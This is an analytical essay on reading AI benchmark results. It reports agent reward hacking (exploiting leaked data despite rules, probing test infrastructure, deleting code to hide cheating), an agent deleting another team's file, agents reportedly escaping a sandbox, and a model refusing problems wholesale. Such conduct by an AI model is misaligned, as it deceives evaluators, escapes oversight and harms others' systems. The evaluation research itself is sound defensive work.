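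In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user. The value to predict is the sum of a part that depends on the row's measured features (about 40% of the variation), an offset specific to that user (about 40%), and random noise (about 20%). A program that uses only the features must leave at least 60% of the variation unexplained. But the same users appear in the training data and the public test, so a program that looks up a user's earlier values can also capture the offset, leaving little more than 20% unexplained. The hidden test has new users, who have no earlier values to look up.

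In another task, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn, and the agent should report that.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents and had two language models judge the runs. On average, the judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in many runs. Across all agents, the rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users, 72.5% on the task with near-copies, and 16.3% on the coin-flip task.

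In half of the runs, the prompt included a rule that a better score did not count if it seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates, overlapping entities or a similar shortcut. The rule lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points, though that increase could be chance.

Some of this may not have been cheating. A shop that wants to predict what its existing customers will spend should use their past purchases. Without the added rule, the prompt told agents to get the lowest error but did not say that the program had to work for new users. That excuse is much weaker for the 54.0% found with the rule in place, because the rule explicitly mentioned overlapping entities.

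### Why the instructions had different effects

Ludwig and colleagues banned actions that an agent can easily recognise before it takes them, such as downloading a file. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge why a score had improved, in tasks where exploiting the shortcut looked much like ordinary data analysis. This probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because many agents in BaitBench did recognise the problem. Among runs that cheated both with and without the rule, the share in which the agent explicitly questioned its method but still submitted the results rose from 9.7% to 26.5% when the rule was present.

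Incentives may explain some of the rest. The software agents risked having their solution discarded, and they could solve most tasks without help. BaitBench's rule carried no such penalty, and an agent that followed it had to accept a visibly worse score after being told to get the best one. The two studies also used different models.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) supports the idea that specific bans and penalties reduce cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. A short instruction to solve the tasks legitimately and not search for answers did not stop the cheating. A longer prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

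None of these studies isolates the cause. A direct test would be to run BaitBench with a ban on looking up users' earlier values and automatic failure for breaking it.

### Specialising or exploiting the test

Even experts sometimes find it hard to tell whether an agent has cheated. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on making slow programs run faster without changing what they do. Some first attempts produced implausible results, including a 493-fold speedup. The largest speedup that passed checking was about 23-fold.

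In one case, the agent studied how the benchmark ran the program and rewrote the code to suit exactly those conditions, without changing the final test code. Engineers do something similar when they measure how people use a program and optimise it for the most common uses. Making a program fast on one kind of data is good engineering if a company will only ever run it on that data.

Cui and colleagues count a gain as legitimate if it remains when an equivalent workload replaces the one in the test. This is sensible if the benchmark is meant to measure a general ability to speed up software. It also means that the same change can be legitimate in one benchmark and a shortcut in another, so designers need to say in advance how widely an improvement should apply. Cui and colleagues added such requirements to the task descriptions and repeated the affected runs. A single expert reviewed the suspicious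 cases, so other experts might have classified some of them differently.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Faulty scoring can also make a capable agent fail. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked for quality, was a standard measure of programming ability from August 2024. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

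OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. Most of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name missing from the description. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as showing that incorrect solutions could pass, which is nearly the opposite of what it found. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because the audited tasks were unusually troublesome, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

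The test was also contaminated. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their published fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Passing such a task is better evidence of inside knowledge than of programming ability, because a capable agent without that knowledge should fail. Evaluators could include a few impossible tasks to detect such shortcuts.

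OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Many tests were again too strict, and others were so incomplete that partial fixes could pass. Human reviewers judged incomplete tests to be the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and an automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

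### Cheating rates by model

Some evaluators now publish how often each model cheats. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private. The figure below for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker, and the others come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, a December 2026 article on the news site InternetUA.

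| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's cheating rates cover other behavior besides tricks that fool a scoring program. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates therefore describe how an agent tends to behave, not how many points cheating adds to its score on any particular benchmark.

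The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance.

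The ranking of models by how often they cheat can change from one test to another. According to Forkast, METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. In AISI's tests, however, GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher cheating rate than GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate in one set of scenarios is therefore only moderate evidence that a model did not cheat on a different benchmark.

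### One habit, many benchmarks

A battery of agent benchmarks may not expose a model that relies on loopholes, because the benchmarks can share similar flaws. In six of the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, the major flaws included poor isolation or reliance on reports that the agent could alter. Those six cover software engineering, command-line work and desktop computer use, so they would look like a varied battery. The flaws that BenchJack found also tended to affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so adding more tasks of the same design would often not help.

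The two versions of SWE-bench show how such similarities arise. Both take their tests from the histories of software projects, where developers wrote each one to check a particular change. The replacement had harder tasks but much of the same problem.

An agent that habitually looks for loopholes may find one in each benchmark, even if the loopholes are technically different. It could then pass every test through that habit and some skill at finding flaws, without a separate coincidence for each one. Further passes would therefore add little evidence of the capability, as when the benchmarks share a shortcut.

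Finding flaws is partly a programming skill, so high scores on such a battery would still be evidence of some programming ability. Cui and colleagues saw shortcuts most often in agents that used GPT-5.5, which also won the most tasks. But AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

The benchmarks in a battery are less likely to share loopholes if they differ in how they score results as well as in subject. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. Reviewers make mistakes too, but an agent can't mislead them by altering a test report.

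### The do-nothing agent

One of the easiest controls is to run an agent that does nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend submitting an empty response to every task and checking whether any earns points. Since this agent has no capabilities, its score directly estimates the lowest pass rate to expect from an incapable agent. If it passes 8% of tasks, the first 8 percentage points of a real agent's score may not be evidence of capability.

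This control finds only tasks that an agent can pass with an empty response. It would have missed most of BenchJack's attacks, which required the agent to do something. Evaluators can also run an agent that gives the same answer to every task, which would reveal some cases of weak matching. To find other loopholes, they need an agent that attacks the scoring, as BenchJack does.

### Isolated scoring

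Isolated scoring means running the scoring program where the agent cannot reach it. The evaluator copies the work out of the agent's environment, treats it as data rather than instructions, and keeps reference answers out of the agent's files. This deals with the flaws that BenchJack's most general attacks exploit, and Wang and colleagues advise designing it in from the start.

However, isolation protects only the scoring. In BaitBench, agents were told not to modify the scoring program and exploited the data instead. Isolation also does not stop an agent from recalling a published fix or passing an incomplete test. Scoring the work again on hidden data can catch some of these cases. On BaitBench's two prediction tasks, the typical gap in error between the public and hidden tests was about 1.0 for runs that the judges called reward hacking and 0.01 for the others. The judges had seen the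 hidden scores, though, so this difference does not independently confirm their verdicts.

The barrier also has to withstand an agent that attacks it. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, but failed. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

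### Reading the logs

Evaluators can also read logs of what the agent did, which can reveal loopholes that nobody anticipated. The US standards agency NIST used this method to find that GPT-5 had solved three tasks on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and o3 one, with solutions from the internet. Because logs are long, evaluators increasingly have language models read them first.

Both people and models miss some cheating. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. The models it tested often wrote nothing about cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a model tried to avoid detection by deleting the code it had used to cheat. People labelled 25 BaitBench runs, most of them difficult, and each of the two main judges agreed with the human label on 19.

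A log can show that an agent used a shortcut, but not whether it needed one. Kouremetis found that the average pass rate in his tests was 41.5%, or 26.1% if cheated passes count as failures. The second figure may be too low, because some of the agents that cheated could have solved the task anyway. This error can be large. In tests by Ludwig and colleagues, Qwen passed in 89.6% of runs with network access and the usual prompt, and in 72.1% of runs it passed with help from a shortcut. Subtracting those leaves 17.5%, yet the same model passed in 76.9% of runs when told to work independently. Some of those passes may have relied on memory that the model didn't report, but rerunning the test with the shortcut blocked or forbidden still measures what the agent can do much better than subtracting every suspicious pass does.

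## How to read a battery with mixed results

Even after evaluators have closed every loophole they can find, most models pass some tests in a battery and fail others. In the standard example, a capable model has a 0.78 chance of passing each test, and a model without the capability has a 0.22 chance. On five independent tests, the capable model is more likely to fail exactly one (41%) than to pass all five (29%).

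### What a failure is worth

The likelihood ratio for a failure is the probability that a capable model fails divided by the probability that a model without the capability fails. In the standard example this is 0.22/0.78, or 0.28, so a failure is about 3.5 times as probable if the model lacks the capability. A pass is more probable by the same factor if the model has it, so one pass and one failure on independent tests cancel exactly, leaving an initial estimate of 50% unchanged. Four passes and one failure have the same effect as three passes, which raise 50% to 98%.

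The exact cancellation happens only because 0.78 and 0.22 add up to 1. Other tests behave differently:

| Type of test | Pass rate if capable | Pass rate if not | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure | Probability after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard example | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Capable models seldom fail | 0.99 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.013 | 5% |
| Capable models often fail | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 | 95% |

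If capable models rarely fail a test, a failure is 78 times as probable for a model without the capability as for one with it, and it takes three passes to outweigh that failure. A failure on a very hard test is only weak evidence against the capability, so a model that proves one unfamiliar theorem but not another is still probably good at proofs. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the tests share a shortcut, a single failure can even raise the estimated probability that the model has the capability, as in the earlier example of nine passes out of ten.

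Some failures are not evidence about the capability. *Relay-Bench* (2026) gave three models problems that chain several subjects, and only 50 of the 90 responses contained a final answer that the scoring program could read. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every encoded problem in one group, apparently because of safeguards against misuse. If a model would refuse a problem whether or not it could solve it, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.

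### Four explanations for a mixed record

Suppose a model passes two multiple-choice tests of word problems, one about shopping and one about travel. It fails a test of probability problems that requires typed answers in JSON, and another that involves finding mistakes in long worked solutions. At least four explanations fit:

- The model can't reason mathematically, and the multiple-choice tests contain shortcuts.
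- It can reason about prices and distances but not about probability, so its capability is narrow.
- It can reason about all of these, but something unrelated blocks it, such as the JSON format or the length of the solutions.
- Solving problems and finding mistakes are different capabilities, and it has only one of them.

A further test can help to separate each pair:

| Explanations | Further test | How to read the result |
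|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts or narrow capability | Remove the suspected shortcut from the tests it passed | A large drop suggests shortcuts; a steady score suggests narrow capability |
| Shortcuts or blocked capability | Remove the unrelated demand from the tests it failed, without adding a shortcut | Continued failure suggests shortcuts; a pass suggests a block |
| Shortcuts or different capabilities | Give new problems of the type it passed, with the shortcut removed | Failure suggests shortcuts; a pass suggests it has at least that capability |
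| Narrow or blocked capability | Swap the formats, with shopping problems in JSON and probability problems in multiple choice | Failure that follows the content suggests narrow capability; failure that follows the format suggests a block |
| Narrow or different capabilities | Ask for both solving and mistake-finding on the same content | Failure on particular content suggests narrow capability; failure on one activity throughout suggests different capabilities |
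| Blocked or different capabilities | Test the demand alone, for example by supplying an answer to put into JSON | Failure suggests a block; success, with the original test still failed, suggests different capabilities |

The format swap needs care, because putting the probability problems into multiple choice may both remove an obstacle and give the model a shortcut. Several explanations can also be true at once. A model may use a shortcut on the shopping problems, handle the travel problems properly and write invalid JSON.

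Whether a model has a narrow capability or the tests measure different capabilities depends partly on how the capability is defined. If "mathematical reasoning" includes probability, a model that can't do probability has a gap in its mathematical reasoning. Results from other models can help show whether it is useful to group the tests under one capability. If most models that pass one test also pass the other, this model's gap is unusual. If many models pass only one, it may be better to report the two separately.

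Evaluators can look for a pattern in the failures more systematically by rating what each item requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides written scales for rating test items on 18 kinds of demand. If a model's failures cluster on items that rate highly on one demand, that demand is the first thing to test alone.

### Four ways to combine scores

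Published results often reduce a mixed record to one number, such as the average, the minimum or the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so low scores affect it much more than they affect the average. A profile lists every score without combining them.

In this invented case, two models have the same average on four tests:

| | Model A | Model B |
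|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70 | 95 |
| Word problems | 70 | 95 |
| Finding mistakes | 70 | 80 |
| Probability | 70 | 10 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | 70 | 30 |
| Minimum | 70 | 10 |

The best rule for combining the scores depends on how the result will be used. A company with equal numbers of all four kinds of problem would get 70% right with either model. If every job involved one problem of each kind, and successes were independent, Model A would complete 24% of jobs and Model B 7%. The harmonic mean and the minimum reflect this difference, though neither predicts its size. A company that needs only arithmetic should choose Model B, but none of the combined scores would show this.

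Now suppose a formatting error caused Model B's 10%, and the model scores 85% once the evaluator fixes it. Model B's average rises to 89%, and it beats Model A on every test. The harmonic mean and the minimum had given the most weight to the one score that measured the wrong thing. The profile would have shown the evaluator which test to check.

Each way of combining test results into one score for a single capability assumes something about how much a failure counts against that capability. A simple average of passes and failures counts a failure against it as much as a pass counts for it, which suits the standard example. Using the lowest score lets one bad result decide the outcome, which makes sense only if capable models almost never do badly. The lowest score also tends to fall as tests are added. If a model would get 70% right in the long run on each of 23 tests with 200 questions,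 its lowest score will typically be about 64%, just by chance. With 20 questions per test, it will be about 50%.

Profiles are useful for real models too. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest total on the expert tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026), 66.2%, but GPT-5.4 was well ahead in finance with 84.65%, so the total would be a poor guide for a bank choosing between them.

Averages can also combine scores that mean different things. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) pools several types of question. It counts a ranking as correct if it is similar enough to the reference ranking, and a written answer as correct if it is close enough in meaning to a reference answer. Gemini 3 scored 24% on the rankings, 63% on the written answers and 57.7% overall. A stricter or looser cutoff for either type would change the total even if the model stayed the same.

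The scoring rule within a test can matter even more. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored 615 questions by a standard rule and by a stricter one called Complete Answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 88.4% under the standard rule and 49.6% under Complete Answer, so neither score means much unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Extra Hard shows how much the choice of average can matter. It replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that draws on similar reasoning skills. Its main measure is the harmonic mean, chosen to reduce the risk that a model gets a good average by excelling at a few tasks. It adds 1 to every task score first because a harmonic mean can't include a zero.

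These are some of the original results, in percent. The average here is over all questions.

| Model | Average | Harmonic mean | Lowest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.9 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9 | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 19.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 is 11 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the average but behind it on the harmonic mean. The reversal depends on very few answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on two tasks of 200 questions each, one about tracking object properties and one about finding meeting times. Three more correct answers on one task and two on the other would have raised its harmonic mean to 10.2%, above Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while adding about 0.1 points to its average.

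Some of the lowest scores may not reflect reasoning ability either. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on four tasks. The benchmark's designers found that scores below chance came mostly from models that ran out of usable output length, so their responses broke down before they reached an answer. These scores therefore reflect a blocked capability, at least in part, and the harmonic mean gives them the most weight. The failures still matter to a user who needs answers to such problems.

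The models' relative performance varied by task in a way that neither total shows. o3-mini scored 90% on counting objects, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o, but 24% on sarcasm, compared with GPT-4o's 38.5%. The reasoning model's advantage was greatest on formal problems and did not extend to every kind of reasoning in the benchmark.

The published abstract of *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) gives the best results as 23.9% for a general-purpose model and 54.2% for a reasoning model. An earlier version gave 9.8% and 44.8%, the harmonic means of the same results. The Inspect Evals version of the test, which other evaluators can run, uses the harmonic mean for the full set and the ordinary average for a smaller set. The smaller set has only 20 questions per task, so chance could have a large effect on its harmonic mean.

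Scores have since risen a lot. Google DeepMind reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, an open model, and 64.8% for the smaller Gemma 4 26B. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard puts Gemma 4 31B first among nine models, though many leading models may simply have no reported score. The gain is probably 20 points, from 54.2%, rather than the 30 points implied by the leaderboard, which gives the earlier best results as 9.8–44.8%. Google DeepMind does not say which average it used, but its figure for the older Gemma 3 27B is 19.3%, close to that model's original average of 18.8% and far from its harmonic mean of 4.9%.

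### Harmony

A benchmark can have a mixed profile inside a single score. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure called Harmony for how evenly a model performs across the subdomains of a benchmark. They first sort the questions into *k* groups by how similarly the model distributes its predictions over words when answering them. If group *i* contains a share *w*ᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is *a*ᵢ, its overall accuracy is *μ* = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. Each group then gets a closeness score,

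*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*)/*h*)²),

which is 1 if the group's accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards zero as they move apart. The width *h* controls how quickly it falls. Multiplying each *K*ᵢ by *w*ᵢ and dividing by the total gives shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

*H* = −(1/log *k*) Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

If the four tests in the invented case were equal groups in one benchmark, Model A would have a Harmony of 1 and Model B about 0.11. Harmony also depends on group size, so a model with equal accuracy on every group would have a Harmony of only 0.68 if one group held 70% of the questions and the other three held 10% each.

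Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that biology questions dominated ARC-Easy, a school science test, so a model good at biology but weaker at physics or geography could get a misleadingly high score. They then removed overly similar questions. Accuracy stayed about the same on high-Harmony benchmarks but changed significantly on low-Harmony ones. Their rule removed more questions where Harmony was low, about 29% at a Harmony of 0.4 compared with 7% at 0.9, so the larger cut may explain part of the difference.

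Larger models did not always perform more evenly. Harmony fell as models got larger in the Qwen and Llama families but rose in Gemma and OLMo. In two OLMo models, Harmony dipped early in training and then rose steadily while average accuracy barely improved, so the average alone would not have shown most of that change.

Harmony is a poor substitute for a profile because its width *h* normally grows in proportion to the spread of the group scores, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. A model that scored 75, 75, 72 and 58 would therefore have the same Harmony as Model B, 0.11, even though its lowest group score is 58% and Model B's is 10%. High Harmony does not rule out a shortcut either, because a model that always picks the longest option could do equally well in every group.

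### Placing every benchmark on one scale

Composite indices combine whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 of them to place models on a single scale of general capability. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is from models evaluated on several benchmarks. A plain average would be unfair because models are evaluated on different sets of benchmarks, some much harder than others.

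The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two.

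The formula makes mixed results look like noise. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but only 39% on WeirdML, the score the formula predicts for a model at 140. With only these scores and equal noise in both, the best-fitting capability is about 148, closer to 150 than to 140 because ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes its score more informative. But a model at 148 should score about 65% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML, so this estimate fits neither result well.

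This calculation assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification. Scores on different benchmarks agree a good deal, as the debate about the general factor showed. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the single scale accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

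But the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second dimension that combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared possible structures in the results of more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard. A single factor predicted held-out answers well, with an AUC of 0.90, but adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95, so the single factor had missed some real structure in the results.

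The index also treats benchmark results as separate evidence once it has accounted for capability, difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without adding information. Hardy and colleagues found that answers to some questions remained related under every structure they tried. If benchmarks in the ECI share errors in the same way, its uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow. A shared shortcut could also raise a model's position. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index can overestimate some models because developers try to do well on benchmarks.

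Epoch AI calls its index's scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This seems right, because a formula with a differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and keep models in nearly the same order while changing the distances between them. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for judging whether one improvement was twice as large as another.

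Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity show some of the differences between domains that a general score hides. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 155 overall but 160 in mathematics, meaning it performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model at 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have usually scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index, though the mathematics gap was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Because Epoch AI scales each index to rise at the same overall pace, these scores can show that a model is unusually good at software, but not whether models are improving faster at software than at mathematics.

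## Choosing between more variety and tighter control

Mixed results are easier to interpret if the designer planned for them. Before building a battery of tests, the designer can decide how varied to make it and how carefully to guard each test against shortcuts, since few budgets are large enough to do both fully.

### Why the two compete

A control for one task rarely works on another, so a designer who adds a task usually has to build new controls for it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to items from ten language data sets, usually to change the right answer. Experts had to decide which changes mattered for each data set. Most changes took 1–3 minutes per item, or 17–50 hours for 1,000 items. Items for parsing, which means working out which words in a sentence depend on which others, took 15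 minutes each, or 250 hours for 1,000.

Formats multiply the work. Four subjects in three formats make 12 sets of items, and an altered version of every set makes 24.

Some controls also reduce variety directly. If the right option is often the longest, a designer can remove that cue by switching the whole battery to typed answers, but every score then depends on how well a model handles typed answers and how the scoring program parses them. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares two formats for multiple-choice questions and finds that picking a lettered option suits tasks that require comparing the options, while completing a text suits tasks about how a passage continues. A battery with one fixed format will therefore often underestimate what models can do.

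Animal researchers face a similar choice. Laboratories standardise their procedures so that they can detect effects with fewer animals, but the results may then hold only under those conditions. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* calls this the "standardization fallacy", a term from Würbel, and describes the alternative, deliberately varying the conditions. Karp (2018), in *Reproducible preclinical research*, discusses evidence that this works. Voelkl and colleagues resampled data from many animal experiments and found that using as few as two laboratories made results more reproducible without requiring more animals.

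### Four plain tests or two controlled ones

Suppose a budget pays for either four plain tests or two controlled ones, and each test checks a different aspect of the capability. As in the standard example, each aspect holds for 90% of capable models and 10% of others, and a plain test has a 70% chance of being sound and a 15% chance of having a shortcut. Control raises the chance of a sound test to 95% and cuts the chance of a shortcut to 2.5%.

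A capable model passes a controlled test with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.88, and a model without the capability passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.12. One pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7.3, compared with 3.5 for a plain test. These are the ratios when a model passes everything:

| | Four plain tests | Two controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shortcuts | (0.78/0.22)⁴ = 158 | (0.88/0.12)² = 54 |
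| One shared shortcut | (0.9⁴ × 0.7 + 0.15) / (0.1⁴ × 0.7 + 0.15) = 4.1 | (0.9² × 0.95 + 0.025) / (0.1² × 0.95 + 0.025) = 23 |

More variety is the better choice when the tests have separate shortcuts, and tighter control is better when they share one. Wrongly choosing variety weakens the evidence more than wrongly choosing control. Starting from even odds, a designer who chooses control when the shortcuts are separate reaches 98% confidence instead of 99%. One who chooses variety when the tests share a shortcut reaches 80% instead of 96%.

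Designers rarely know which row applies. If the tests have a 10% chance of sharing all their faults under either design, the ratio is 23 for the four plain tests and 47 for the two controlled ones. The designs are equally good when that chance is about 3.4%. This suggests controlling the most likely shared shortcut first, and adding more variety only when one shortcut is very unlikely to be enough to pass every test.

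Few batteries meet that condition without deliberate effort. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) points out that tasks in the same benchmark tend to share data sources, design choices and scoring procedures. The audits of agent benchmarks also found similar flaws in different benchmarks.

### What the rule assumes

The example assumes that control doubles the cost of a test. If the shortcuts are separate and the system passes every test, controlled tests give stronger evidence for the same budget only when each costs less than about 1.6 times as much as a plain test. Costs that low may be common, because Gardner and colleagues found that altering items takes a small fraction of the effort of creating a new data set. If control added a third to the cost, the budget for four plain tests would buy three controlled ones, and passing all three would give a ratio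 of 394, compared with 158 for passing the four plain tests.

A weaker control that raised the chance of a sound test only to 85% would lower the ratio for passing both controlled tests to 28 with separate shortcuts and 9 with a shared one. The example also assumes that control removes faults that make every model fail. This assumption matters little, because the ratios would be 51 and 21 if control removed only shortcuts.

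The comparison also covers only a model that passes everything. A capable model has a 77% chance of passing both controlled tests, but only a 37% chance of passing four plain ones with separate shortcuts. Before the results are in, it makes more sense to compare how often each design would lead to the right verdict. Suppose the evaluator accepts whichever explanation the results make more probable, and tosses a coin if they are equal:

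| | Four plain tests | Two controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, separate shortcuts | 88% | 88% |
| Right verdict, shared shortcut | 83% | 88% |

On this measure, variety has no advantage even when the shortcuts are separate. A perfect record on varied tests has a higher ratio, but capable models achieve one less often, and the two effects offset each other.

However, these numbers leave out coverage, which is a reason to prefer variety. Claiming that a model can reason about prices, probabilities and proofs requires tests of all three, even if the tests of two are well controlled. Psychologists face a related problem when they choose between broad and narrow measures of personality. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* (1996) finds that broad measures may predict job performance better than narrow ones, although many researchers assumed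 the opposite.

### Spreading a budget over benchmarks

Measurements from real agent tests also favour variety in one respect. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs by 54 models on nine agent benchmarks. The models worked through 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy and colleagues wanted to know how reliably such data rank the underlying models. Their measure is

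reliability = lasting differences between models / (lasting differences + error),

where both quantities are variances. If *N* tasks are spread evenly over *B* benchmarks and each model uses *A* scaffolds, the error is

*s*/*A* + (*u* + *v*/*A*)/*B* + (*t* + *e*/*A*)/*N*.

Here *s* measures how much some models benefit from particular scaffolds, *u* from particular benchmarks, and *v* from particular combinations of the two. The last term covers differences between tasks (*t*) and other variation (*e*). Adding tasks reduces only that term. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks reduces the middle term without increasing the others.

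With the same number of tasks, projected reliability was about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for all nine benchmarks. Adding any number of similar tasks to a single benchmark would have raised its reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests website use, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Using fewer tasks from more benchmarks could also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimated that about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

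These projections assume that adding a benchmark brings no overhead beyond its tasks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) does count overhead. It compares choosing whole benchmarks with choosing random questions from all of them, and deducts a fixed overhead from the question budget for each benchmark used. With a budget of 110 questions and an overhead of 10 per benchmark, overhead took up 82% of the budget when questions were chosen at random, and whole benchmarks did better. A compromise, such as many questions from a few benchmarks, would probably have beaten the random questions, but the paper did not test one.

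A more serious limitation is that a ranking can be reliable even if it reflects a shortcut rather than a capability. If one model habitually exploited loopholes on all nine benchmarks, its advantage would appear in the analysis as a lasting difference between models. Spreading tasks more widely would then make the misleading ranking more reliable.

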